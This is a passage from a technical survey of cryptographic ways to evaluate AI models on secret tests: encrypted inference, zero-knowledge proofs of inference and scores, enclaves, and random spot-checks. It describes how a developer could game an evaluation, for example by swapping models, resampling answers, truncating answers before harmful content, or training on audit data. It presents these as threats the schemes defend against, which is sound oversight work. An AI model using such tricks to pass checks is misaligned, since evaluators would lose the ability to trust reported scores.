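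Ma and colleagues report some of the fastest two-party results. Their system processed a 64-token prompt with Llama-3.1-8B in 10.6 seconds on two GPUs, one for each party, compared with 12.5 seconds for Sigma. The run also used up 160 gigabytes of keys, which took 6.6 seconds to generate. They assume a dealer and semi-honest parties. They also treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise, because they had in mind a user splitting a prompt between two servers that do not collude. To protect a developer's weights, the parties would have to secret-share the weights too, which adds communication to the matrix multiplications.

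An evaluator and a developer would normally be in different buildings or countries, so the network between them can greatly increase the running time. Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds for BERT-base but projected 9.9 seconds over a connection of 400 megabytes per second with a 4-millisecond delay.

Two parties can also use homomorphic encryption for the matrix multiplications and secret sharing for the rest. This hybrid needs no dealer, but one such system, BumbleBee, takes 832 seconds per token on a 7-billion-weight model, according to Das and colleagues. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that their system, EncFormer, runs 1.3 to 9.8 times faster than earlier hybrids on BERT- and GPT-style models.

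Adding a third party makes multiplication simpler. Each secret is split into three shares, and each party holds two of them. To multiply, each party combines its shares and sends one message, so the parties don't need a triple. *MPCache* (2025) uses this method, which it takes from PUMA (2023). Das and colleagues still use PUMA as their reference for three parties, and report that it takes 164 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion weights. They cite it for hiding a user's prompt, but the same sharing can also hide the weights.

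A regulator could serve as the third party in a test. But any two of the three parties together hold all the shares, so the developer would have to trust the regulator not to pool its shares with the evaluator's.

Homomorphic encryption has improved fastest. Park et al. cite a 2025 system that took 295 seconds on eight H100s to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B. In November 2026, You et al. did the same in 25.3 seconds on eight H100s, using software that automatically divides the work among GPUs, and in 94.5 seconds on one. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) describes Themis, which has public code and took about 366 seconds on one H100.

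These times cover only reading the prompt. Writing the answer takes further work for each token, and Park and colleagues measured 33 seconds per token with Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090s, which are consumer GPUs. They used prompts of up to 4,096 tokens but encrypted only the last 128. An evaluator could likewise send public instructions and examples unencrypted and encrypt only the question. *Cachemir* (2026) also covers writing the answer, and Yu and colleagues made that stage 1.5 to 2.1 times faster by combining CKKS and TFHE. Yu and colleagues assume that both the server's weights and the client's prompt are confidential, which matches a secret test, but they also assume that the parties are semi-honest.

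Most of these systems also lose some accuracy because they approximate the model to gain speed. Ma and colleagues found scores within 0.6 percentage points of the originals on small models. Yu and colleagues' system raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1.4% on average, while an older scheme that moved every non-linear function to TFHE raised it by 116%. An evaluator should first run the encrypted version on public questions and compare its answers with the ordinary model's.

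Another group of systems gives up some protection for speed. In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), a user masks each input, sends it to a server for the matrix multiplications, then removes the mask and computes softmax and the other functions locally. The server does almost no extra work, and the user can check its results. But the weights must be public, so the method suits open models that an evaluator lacks the hardware to run. A similar system, MOSAIC, also hides the model from the server, but it doesn't check the results and needs a trusted GPU, such as one inside an enclave, to do the masking. It therefore still requires trust in a chip, but on fewer machines.

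### Bel-0

On 30 November 2026, Belfort, a spin-off from a cryptography laboratory in Leuven, released Bel-0, a homomorphic system that anyone can try. According to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), the system runs Llama 3.1 8B at about two tokens per second on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and starts answering within five seconds. Belfort calls Bel-0 the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data, but academic groups had already run Llama-3-8B on encrypted prompts, so its main advance is speed.

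Bel-0 hides the prompt and the answer from Belfort and its cloud provider. It doesn't need to protect the model's weights, because it runs Llama, whose weights are public. In a secret test, the developer would take Belfort's place and use its own weights, and Bel-0 does not demonstrate that the evaluator would learn nothing about them.

| System | Who cannot read the questions | Weights | Model tested | Time |
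|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUCE with EzPC | The developer | Hidden from the evaluator | Llama-2-7B | 12.3 s per question |
| Ma and colleagues | Two servers that do not collude | Public | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 s per pass over 64 tokens |
| PUMA | Three servers, no two of which collude | Can be shared among the servers | 7 billion weights | 164 s per token |
| Park and colleagues | The server, for the encrypted part | Known to the server | Llama-2-7B | 33 s per token |
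| You and colleagues | The server | Known to the server | Llama-3-8B | 25.3 s to read 128 tokens |
| Bel-0 | Belfort and its cloud provider | Public | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 s per token |

At two tokens per second, the million tokens of the running example would take about 5.8 days, or slightly less because a model processes the question tokens together. The same Llama model would take 6.3 days at the speed Schnabl and colleagues measured in an enclave with four processor cores and no GPU. On a single ordinary L40S GPU it would take 82 minutes, so Bel-0 is about 100 times slower even though it runs on eight newer GPUs.

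The 70-billion-weight model in the example would take about seven weeks, or roughly 4.4 seconds per token, if the time grew in proportion to the number of weights. Das and colleagues projected 7.6 minutes per token for a homomorphic system at this size, and even that assumed a batch of 32 queries. If Bel-0's speed holds up at larger sizes, their projection looks far too pessimistic. Das and colleagues also projected about two minutes per pass for Sigma, with 1.4 terabytes of keys for each query.

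The questions in a test are independent, so ten systems like Bel-0 could finish the 8-billion-weight version in about 14 hours. An evaluator could reasonably wait that long for an important result, though the run would occupy 80 GPUs. For now, Belfort advises people to use Bel-0 only with test data, which rules out a secret question set.

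## Zero-knowledge proofs that a committed model gave an answer

Most of the encrypted systems hide the question from the developer but don't stop it from answering with a different model. A proof of inference shows that each answer came from weights the developer committed to beforehand. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker, but the developer sees the questions in plain text.

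### What a proof guarantees

The developer is the prover and the evaluator is the verifier. A proof system is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound if a prover can almost never convince the verifier of a false one. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

Soundness is measured by the probability that a cheating prover succeeds. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving that an open model gave an answer, and puts this probability at 2^−103 per attempt. A proof system is zero-knowledge if a program with no access to the weights, called a simulator, could produce proofs that look like real ones when given the verifier's random numbers in advance. A real proof then contains no information about the weights. The system in *Sable* is sound but not zero-knowledge.

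Most of these systems begin as an exchange in which the prover fixes some data and the verifier replies with a random challenge. The Fiat–Shamir transform turns this exchange into a single file by having the prover compute each challenge as a hash of everything it has sent so far. A dishonest prover can then try many variants of its data until the hash gives a favorable challenge, so its chance of success has to be multiplied by the number of attempts. With 2^64 attempts, Sable's figure rises to 2^−39, about one in 550 billion.

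The claim itself has the form

y = F(W, x, r)

where x is the question, y is the answer, W is the committed weights, r is a random seed for choosing words, and F is the exact arithmetic of the model. Proving it takes four steps:

1. The developer commits to W.
2. It rewrites F in whole numbers.
3. It proves the matrix products, which make up most of the arithmetic.
4. It proves the remaining functions with lookup tables.

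### Committing to billions of weights

A single hash of the weights file would commit the developer to the model, but checking one weight against it would require the whole file. Provers such as Sable and FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, therefore use a Merkle tree. The developer hashes small blocks of data, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. To open a block, the developer reveals it and one neighbouring hash per level, and the verifier recomputes the path to the top.

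The developer expands the data with an error-correcting code before hashing it. Changing even one weight changes at least half of the expanded file, so opening a modest number of random places is enough to expose a false claim. Sable opens 153 per proof.

Each opening also shows the verifier a few numbers computed from the weights. Solberg calculates that after about 19,000 proofs a client could solve for every weight in the model. If the evaluator in the running example asked for one proof per question, it would reach that number after 19 tests of 1,000 questions. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but the developer has to make a new commitment after at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

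### Rewriting the model in whole numbers

Models normally compute in floating point, which rounds after every operation. The result can change with the software, the number of questions processed together and the order of the additions, so there is no single correct answer to prove. Proof systems instead use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. They can imitate floating-point rounding, but *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) found that this could make proving more than 1,200 times slower.

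Developers instead quantise the model to integers. For a group of numbers X and b bits, the usual scale is

s = max|X| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

and each number x becomes x/s, rounded. If the largest weight in a group is 1.27 and each gets eight bits, the scale is 1.27/127 = 0.01. A weight of 0.538 becomes 54, which stands for 0.54.

A prover could exploit wraparound to cheat: if numbers wrapped at 100, it could pass off 7 × 15 = 105 as 5. Sable wraps at a prime of about 2.13 billion and keeps every intermediate result small enough to prevent this. For example, a sum of 32,768 products of eight-bit numbers stays below 537 million.

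The model also has to round results back to a small size after each multiplication. Suppose it divides 143 by 8 and rounds down. The prover supplies the quotient, 17, and the remainder, 7, and the verifier checks that 8 × 17 + 7 = 143 and that the remainder is between 0 and 7. Without the limit on the remainder, the prover could claim a quotient of 10 and a remainder of 63.

### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

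In each layer, the model multiplies a matrix A, which holds the numbers for the text so far, by a matrix B of weights, to get a matrix C. The verifier can check C without redoing the multiplication by using a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published in the 1970s. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

and a random vector r = (1, 2).

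1. Multiply B by r, which gives (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23).
2. Multiply A by that result, which gives (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143).
3. Multiply C by r, which gives (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143).

The two results agree, as they must if C = AB. If the prover changes the 50 to 51, the last step gives (63, 145) and the check fails. With r = (1, 0), the check would miss this error, because r multiplies the second column of C by zero and both results are (19, 43).

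The chance of missing an error can be as high as one half if each entry of r is 0 or 1, but it is at most one in 2.13 billion if each entry can take any of the 2.13 billion values that Sable's prime allows. Multiplying two matrices that each have 5,000 rows and columns takes 125 billion multiplications by the ordinary method, while checking the product takes 75 million.

The verifier must choose r after the prover has fixed C. A prover who knew that r would be (1, 2) could replace the bottom row of C with (45, 49), and the check would still give 45 + 98 = 143.

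### The sum-check protocol

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have the weight matrix B, but in a secret test the evaluator may not have access to the weights. Many provers for language models therefore use the sum-check protocol, which leaves the verifier with individual values to check against the commitment.

The bottom-right entry of C is a sum of two products, 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The line a(x) = 3 + x passes through the two numbers from A, with a(0) = 3 and a(1) = 4. The line b(x) = 6 + 2x does the same for B, with b(0) = 6 and b(1) = 8. The prover now claims that a(0)b(0) + a(1)b(1) = 50.

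1. The prover sends the product of the two lines, g(x) = 2x² + 12x + 18.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and computes g(5) = 128.
4. The prover opens a(5) = 8 and b(5) = 16, and the verifier checks that 8 × 16 = 128.

A prover who claims 51 has to send a different formula in the first step, such as 2x² + 13x + 18, which gives 18 + 33 = 51. At x = 5 this formula gives 133, but the committed numbers still give 128. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, so a check at a random point chosen from billions almost always catches the false claim.

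For longer sums, the protocol repeats this step, halving the number of terms each round. Qwen2.5-32B, the main model in Solberg's tests, has layers 5,120 numbers wide, so each entry of a matrix product is a sum of 5,120 terms. The prover pads this sum to 8,192 terms and proves it in 13 rounds. To cover all the entries of C at once, the verifier first asks for a random weighted sum of them, much as Freivalds' vector combines the columns.

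At the end of the protocol the verifier has one claimed value for the weights and one for A. It checks the first against the commitment. A is the output of earlier steps, so its claimed value becomes the next thing to prove. The proof therefore runs backwards through the model, starting at the answer and ending at the question, which the verifier already knows.

### Lookup tables for the other functions

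Softmax and the other functions between the matrix products are easier to handle in zero-knowledge proofs than in encrypted computation, because the prover sees every number and only has to show that it used the right values. The prover and verifier agree on a table that lists every allowed input with its correct output, and the prover shows that every input-output pair it used is in the table. Sable's table for the exponential in softmax has about 8.4 million entries.

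The prover first turns each input-output pair into one number, using a random multiplier. Suppose the table then contains 2, 3 and 5, and the model's run used 3, 5 and 3. The prover commits to how often it used each entry: 0, 2 and 1 times. The verifier picks a random number Z and checks that

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 3) = 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5)

With Z = 10, both sides are 17/35. If the prover had used 4, which is not in the table, instead of 5, the left side would be 19/42. The right side would almost certainly not match, because the prover had to fix the counts before knowing Z. The proof doesn't list the individual lookups, because a version of the sum-check protocol checks these sums too.

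Because the arithmetic wraps around, if a prover used the same wrong value a number of times exactly equal to the prime, its fractions would add up to zero and the check would miss it. This could happen in a long text, since a proof over 16,384 tokens makes about 720 billion lookups. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most about a billion and checks each group separately.

### Why proving is slower than running the model

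Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give several reasons for the slowdown. GPUs are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover must also commit to every intermediate value the model computes. For one text of 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers, roughly 18 times the model's number of weights. These don't fit in the GPU's memory, so Sable works through the model layer by layer and recomputes values it can't store.

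A prover can check every position of a long answer in one pass because it already has the whole answer, unlike a model that is still writing it. The work on the weights is also largely the same whether a proof covers one text or several, so proving texts in a batch takes less time per text. Sable proved four 4,096-token texts together in 2.74 times the time it needed for one.

### From zkLLM to FlashProve

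Early tools such as EZKL (2023) translated a neural network into a circuit for a general-purpose proof system. In 2024, zkLLM combined sum-check with lookups and proved one forward pass of Llama-2-13B over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on an A100 GPU. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues proved inference for GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights, in under 25 seconds on an ordinary processor.

*NANOZK* proves each layer separately, with a proof of constant size. The time to prove attention, the part of a layer that relates each token to earlier ones, grew from 0.9 seconds at a width of 16 numbers to 184 seconds at 256, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the Italian technology company noze's review of published figures. NANOZK's measurements of a whole layer stop at a width of 128, and the paper projects about 68 seconds per layer at 768, the width of GPT-2. Checking only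 some of the layers would save work, but full soundness requires checking them all.

Sable and FlashProve work on much larger models. Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for users to confirm which model answered them, and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with agreed limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts, which means it uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case about 16 billion of 400.7 billion. According to Solberg, FlashProve proved 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds on one H100.

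Attestable is a start-up that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026. With Gemma 4 31B on one H100, it reports 53 tokens per second for a single 16,000-token text and 77 for four shorter texts at once. noze points out that the company's technical post does not name its proof system or include a soundness analysis, so outsiders can't check its security claims. The post also omits how much memory the prover needs.

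The table applies these speeds to the million tokens of the running example.

| System | Model and GPU | Time for a million tokens | Size of one proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B, A100 | 4.5 days | Under 200 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, RTX PRO 6000 | 4 to 7 hours | 135 to 346 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, H100 | 2.5 hours | 18.8 MB | Yes |
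| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, H100 | 3.6 to 5.2 hours | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | According to the company |

To compare models of different sizes, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of weights and tokens. zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token, and Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75. For a model with 32.5 billion weights, zkLLM would need about 11 days for the running example and Sable 4 to 7 hours, on one GPU each. Some of the gain comes from hardware, since Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100 and a higher clock speed. Sable also saves time by not hiding the weights. FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds per weight used, including the time to hide the weights, although its shorter texts make attention faster to prove.

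If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the 70-billion-weight model in the running example would take Sable 9 to 15 hours. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Solberg cites, the test would cost $11 to $17 for the smaller model and $23 to $37 for the larger one. An evaluator could finish sooner by spreading the questions over several GPUs.

The overhead of proving depends on the baseline used for running the model. Sable's proofs of Qwen2.5-32B take 41 to 50 times as long as running its own integer version of the model on the same text, but about 90 times as long as running the model on a standard, faster server. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. In Solberg's tests, the model generated only 16 tokens after a long prompt. Answers of several hundred tokens should give a lower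 ratio, because the model takes longer to generate a token than to process a prompt token, but the prover does not.

Text length is a tighter limit than cost. FlashProve's published results cover 1,024 tokens, and Attestable supports up to 16,000, although Gemma 4 31B can handle 256,000. Sable's longest proof covered 16,384 tokens, and Sable ran out of memory at 32,768. Attention work grows with the square of the length, so running the prover for longer will not remove these limits alone. All three systems can handle the running example's 1,000 tokens per question, but not a test in which a model works as an agent for hours, reading files and running programs.

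### What integers do to accuracy

The proof covers the integer model, which differs slightly from the one the developer trained. Solberg compared the two on encyclopaedia text from WikiText-2 and on the MMLU and GSM8K benchmarks.

| Model | Increase in perplexity | Positions with the same top choice of token | MMLU, original and integer | GSM8K, original and integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.3% | 86.3% | 83.2%, 81.8% | 88.6%, 88.0% |
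| Qwen3-32B | 6.6% | 82.4% | 81.8%, 80.4% | 93.9%, 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.9% | 88.7% | 79.6%, 78.0% | 92.7%, 91.4% |

The benchmark losses are smaller than the three-point margin of error on a 1,000-question test, but they all go in the same direction, so a test for dangerous abilities has the same weakness here as with a compressed model in an enclave. The scores also don't capture changes in behaviour. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. FlashProve's top choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text, and its developers ran no task benchmarks. FlashProve also starts from a version of Maverick that a third party had already compressed to four bits per weight.

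Yoon and colleagues tested integer conversions on nine language models to see what reduces accuracy. Rounding the numbers that flow through the model reduced it much more than rounding the weights. Lookup tables could be the largest source of error, and in several large models the main source was the table for one over the square root, which models use to keep their numbers at a steady size. Enlarging only that table restored nearly all the lost quality. Smaller tables and shorter numbers elsewhere often reduced proving time less than expected.

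Solberg traced about a third of the accuracy gap in Qwen2.5-32B to the eight-bit numbers that attention compares. Using 12-bit numbers instead would close that part of the gap, but proving would take an estimated 1.3 times as long for 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long for 16,384. Attestable avoids some of the accuracy loss by proving the functions between matrix products in floating point and converting only the matrix products to integers.

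A developer can make the public model the same as the proved one by serving the integer version to everyone. Solberg built a server for this version that was slightly faster than a standard 8-bit server with one user. With 32 users, it reached 79% of the standard server's speed but took 2.7 times as long to read their prompts.

If a developer keeps serving the original model, some of its answers will differ from the integer version's and cannot be proved. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that these failures also depend on the model's hidden numbers and could gradually reveal something about them. Song's alternative commits to the floating-point model itself, checks randomly chosen pieces of the computation and accepts differences as small as ordinary rounding. With the default settings, however, a developer can replace almost half of the tokens in an answer and still pass, which would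 be enough to change the letter in a multiple-choice answer. Stricter settings allow fewer replacements but increase proving time.

### Proving text that the model chose at random

Language models usually pick each token at random, with more likely tokens chosen more often. A dishonest developer can therefore also cheat without changing the weights, by generating several answers and submitting a correct one. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, ten attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one correct answer, and each of the ten answers would have a valid proof.

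Sable prevents this by letting the evaluator contribute to the random seed. The evaluator sends a nonce with the question, and the seed r is a hash of the nonce, the weight commitment, the question and the sampling settings. The prover must show that each token follows from the seed. For example, if three tokens have weights of 50, 30 and 20 and the seed gives 63 on a scale from 0 to 99, the model must pick the second token, which covers 50 to 79. Sable's table rounds very small probabilities to zero, so a token less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the top choice can never appear.

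A developer could still refuse to answer until the evaluator sends a nonce that gives a good result. Solberg suggests counting refusals, and in a test the evaluator could mark a missing proof as a wrong answer. The evaluator can also have the model always pick the most likely token, which removes the randomness but tests a setting that users may not have.

Sable also proves that the answer ended at either the model's own stop marker or the agreed maximum length. FlashProve doesn't check this, so a truncated answer passes as complete. On a safety test, a developer could cut an answer off just before the harmful part. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling either. By default, each of its proofs covers one token, the most likely one after the given text, which is enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. An optional setting checks every token of a longer answer, but accepts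 some tokens that are not the model's most likely choice.

### What the verifier still has to trust

A proof is useful only if the verifier has the right commitment. Anyone can recompute an open model's commitment from the published weights, but only the developer can supply a secret model's. Proofs against a secret model's commitment therefore show that all the answers came from the same model, but not that it is the model the developer sells. Public users would need proofs against the same commitment to establish that. The lookup tables and scaling constants also have to be fixed in advance, since a developer who could choose the tables later could use them to change the model.

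The evaluator also has to see the exact input. Sable rejects a proof if the developer has placed hidden instructions before the question, because the verifier would be checking a different text. Commercial services often add such instructions. Song's design includes them in the commitment, so the developer can't change them between questions without the evaluator noticing.

The last dependency is the software, since a bug in the verifier could let a false proof through. FlashProve's developers proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that its protocol is sound, complete and zero-knowledge, but they have only tested the programs that implement it. Solberg corrupted each message of a sample proof in turn and confirmed that Sable rejected every corrupted version. Song provides verifiers in Rust and Python, so an evaluator can run both and look for disagreements.

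## Proving a score on a secret test set

A proof of inference hides the weights from the evaluator but not the questions from the developer, which has to run the model on each question and use every intermediate result to make the proof. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines verifiable testing so that only the weights are secret. The questions, the answer key, a hash of the weights and a pass mark are all public. The proof shows that the model whose weights match the hash earned a certain score on that test.

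Whoever makes a proof must have the underlying data, but can hide it from the people who check the proof. *pvCNN* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2022) observes that most earlier systems hide either the model or the test data, depending on which one the prover keeps private. Hiding the test data is enough for an open-weight model, because the evaluator can download the model, run the test privately and prove the score to the public without publishing any questions. If the model is also secret, neither the developer nor the evaluator has both the weights and the questions, so neither can make the proof alone.

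### From single answers to a proved score

The first proofs of accuracy covered simple models and public data. In 2020, a system called zkDT handled decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. It let a tree's owner prove the tree's accuracy on a public dataset without revealing the tree. In 2021, zkCNN did the same for convolutional networks, which recognise images.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, extended the idea to almost any kind of model. The developer publishes a hash of its weights, H(W), and makes one proof per test item, showing that a model with that hash gives the output f(x) for the input x. A further proof can then combine N items into one claim:

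(Π, H(W), (1/N) Σ |y_i − f(x_i)|)

Here y_i is the correct answer to item i. Π is a proof that all the individual proofs are valid and that the average is correct. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, the average is the error rate.

The developer can also publish the individual proofs as a bundle instead of combining them. This takes less computation, and readers can use the bundle to calculate other measures, such as whether a face-recognition model does worse on some groups of people. But the bundle reveals all the outputs, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. A combined proof that releases only the score avoids this, but someone has to check the scoring code. It is also hard to build for tests in which the model writes a program, because the proof has to cover running the program too.

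South and colleagues tested eight kinds of model. A proof took 0.1 seconds for a linear regression, 3.1 seconds for a small image network with 19,800 weights, and 2,781 seconds for nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 weights. Each nanoGPT proof covers one token, so 1,000 one-letter answers would take 32 days on one machine. The 2026 provers take hours to prove a test of this size on models more than 60,000 times larger.

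Because proofs are slow to generate, South and colleagues proposed "predict, then prove". The developer answers immediately and saves the question, the answer and the weight hash, which takes almost no compute. The developer generates the proof later, perhaps only if someone challenges the answer. If a challenge costs c and exposes a cheat with probability p, a reward of c/p for exposing a cheat covers the challenger's costs on average.

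A proof made after the answer was given shows only that the committed model can produce that answer, not that the developer used the model at the time. With random sampling, the model can produce almost any answer unless the parties fixed the seed in advance.

South and colleagues used public test data, and they acknowledge that a developer could train a model to do well on a known benchmark and then prove its score honestly. They also sketch a private benchmark whose owner publishes only a hash of the questions and proves separate facts about them. This hides the questions from the public but not from the developer making the proofs.

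Another approach is to check the training data for the test questions. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its training data and proves, step by step, that training on that data produced the committed weights. Anyone can then send a function of the data and weights, such as a search for a copyrighted work, and the developer runs it and proves the result. An evaluator could use this to look for its own questions after a test, but a simple search would miss reworded copies. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved training only for image classifiers and small recommender systems, at costs starting at $108 and $10 respectively.

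### Fixing the weights before revealing the questions

The simplest way to use a proof with a secret test is to reveal the questions only after the developer can no longer change the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) calls this order "commit, sample, prove".

1. The developer sends the evaluator a commitment to its weights.
2. The evaluator draws n questions at random from some larger source and sends them.
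3. The developer proves that the committed model's error rate on those questions is below the agreed limit.

A developer that knows the questions before committing to a model can build one that passes the test and fails elsewhere. Luck and colleagues made models that scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. They judged six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable to this kind of attack.

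They also work out what a pass says about questions that were not on the test. Suppose the evaluator wants a true error rate of at most t and passes any model whose observed error rate is at most t + δ. The chance of failing a good model, and the chance of passing one whose true error rate is above t + 2δ, are each at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 questions and δ = 0.02, this probability is below 0.1%. If t is 20%, a model passes with up to 22% wrong, and the evaluator can be confident that its true error rate is at most 24%. With the running example's 1,000 questions, the same confidence needs δ of about 0.06, so a pass would show only that the true error rate is below about 32%. The formula is a worst-case bound, so the real uncertainty is smaller. The guarantee also applies only to questions from the same source as the test set, and that source is hard to define if experts wrote the questions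 by hand.

The developer must not be able to choose among several commitments after seeing the questions. Suppose it committed to 20 models that each get 70% of such questions right, and their errors were independent. On 1,000 questions, the best of the 20 would score about 73% by luck. The evaluator should therefore accept only one commitment per test and count a missing proof as a failure. The commitment also has to cover any hidden instructions and the sampling settings.

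The main drawback is that each test works only once, because the developer can train its next model on the questions. Luck and colleagues think secure audits are unlikely when the test data is public or the developer learned most of it in an earlier audit. An evaluator can make its questions last longer by revealing only some of them in each test, so a pool of 10,000 would be enough for ten tests of 1,000. Several developers could also commit on the same day and receive the same questions together, so that none could train on them first.

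The method does not suit questions that are themselves dangerous, because the developer ends up with all of them. For ordinary knowledge or reasoning tests, the evaluator only has to keep writing new questions, as ARC Prize does.

The parts needed to prove a score on a secret test set already exist. Several provers can show that a language model's answers came from committed weights, and Luck and colleagues' scheme works with any sound proof system. FlashProve suits a secret model better than Sable because Sable's proofs gradually reveal the weights.

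### Making the proof inside an enclave

The parties can keep the questions secret even after the test by running the prover inside an enclave. They load the weights and encrypted questions as in an ordinary enclave test, and the enclave releases only the score, the proof, and the hashes of the weights and questions.

An attacker who broke the enclave could read the questions and forge the enclave's signature, but could not forge the score, because the proof depends on mathematics and not on the chip. The proof would also stay valid if the chip maker later revoked faulty firmware, so the parties would not have to rerun the test.

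If the developer hosts the machine, the weights never leave the developer's premises, and only the secrecy of the questions depends on the enclave. A neutral host would make it harder to extract the questions by physically attacking the machine, but the developer would then have to rely on the enclave to keep its weights secret.

The proof would also keep the questions on the machine for longer. An ordinary GPU can finish the running example in 82 minutes with a small model, while the 2026 provers need 2.5 to 7 hours with larger models. If staff from both sides guard the server, they have to stay until the proof is finished.

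The software would also need changes before outsiders could check the score. Sable assumes that whoever checks the proof knows the question, which is true of the evaluator but not of the public. A public proof would have to keep the questions secret too, and show only that they match a published hash.

The published timings for FlashProve, Sable and Attestable were not measured in enclaves, so the slowdown from combining proofs with enclaves is unknown. Bing and colleagues' enclave system produces proofs, but they cover compliance with its secrecy labels, not a model's answers.

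### Proving a computation on encrypted questions

The third approach uses cryptography instead of relying on the chip maker. The evaluator encrypts the questions, the developer runs the model on them without decrypting them, and a proof shows that the developer did the computation correctly. Encryption alone cannot show that the computation was correct, and Peng and colleagues point out that secure multi-party computation usually assures only the participants of this.

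Weng and colleagues built such a system, pvCNN, for networks that recognise images. They intended it for an online marketplace where developers sell models, outside testers contribute secret test images, and later buyers want a score they can check.

1. The developer splits the network into a private first part and a less sensitive second part.
2. Each tester sends images under homomorphic encryption, and the developer runs the first part on them.
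3. An outside server receives the first part's results in decrypted form and runs the second part.
4. The developer and the server prove their steps, and a final proof combines the results from all testers.

Weng and colleagues split the network because computing on encrypted data was 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary computing, and proving that computation takes even more computing power. The split lets the server learn the second part of the model and might let it reconstruct test images from the results it receives. Weng and colleagues train the model in a way that makes reconstruction harder, but this gives no mathematical guarantee.

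They also sped up the proofs by rewriting many image operations as one large matrix multiplication. For large matrices, proving was nearly 14 times faster than the older method they compared against. The system is a proof of concept for image networks and is far from handling a large language model. If only the evaluator needs to be convinced, a check that takes less computation might be enough. Weng and colleagues describe an earlier system that attaches a kind of tamper-evident tag to the encrypted data, but only a verifier chosen in advance can check it.

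The parties could use multi-party computation instead of homomorphic encryption. Rajore and colleagues mention protocols that protect against cheating parties, but these are slower than the one they timed. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues rejected multi-party computation for their audits because it sends too much data. They estimated that training an eight-layer image network with protection against cheating parties could require up to five petabytes of messages and cost $450,000 in network fees. Testing needs much less computation than training, but a language model is also much larger than that network. The parties would also still need a way to check that the developer's secret shares match its committed weights.

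The table compares the arrangements, assuming that the proofs are zero-knowledge.

| Arrangement | Question secrecy | Weight secrecy | Correctness | Model identity | No extra leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs on a public test | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if only the score comes out |
| Commit, then reveal | Until the developer commits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: the developer keeps the questions |
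| Proof in an enclave that the developer hosts | Depends on the enclave | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the enclave's program |
| pvCNN | Partly: the server sees intermediate results | First part of the model only | Yes | Yes | No: the server learns part of the model |

### Checking a random sample of answers

An evaluator does not have to check every answer to catch a developer that cheats on many of them. The developer first commits to all its answers, and the evaluator then picks some at random and asks for proofs. If the developer faked a fraction f of the answers and the evaluator checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one fake is

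1 − (1 − f)^k

To raise a score from 70% to 75% on 1,000 questions, a developer has to fake at least 50 answers, because each fake turns at most one wrong answer into a right one. That makes f at least 0.05, so 60 checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one fake. The exact chance is slightly higher, because the evaluator never checks the same answer twice.

| Score raised from 70% to | Answers faked | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for 95% |
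|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50 | 95% | 59 |
| 72% | 20 | 70% | 149 |
| 71% | 10 | 45% | 299 |

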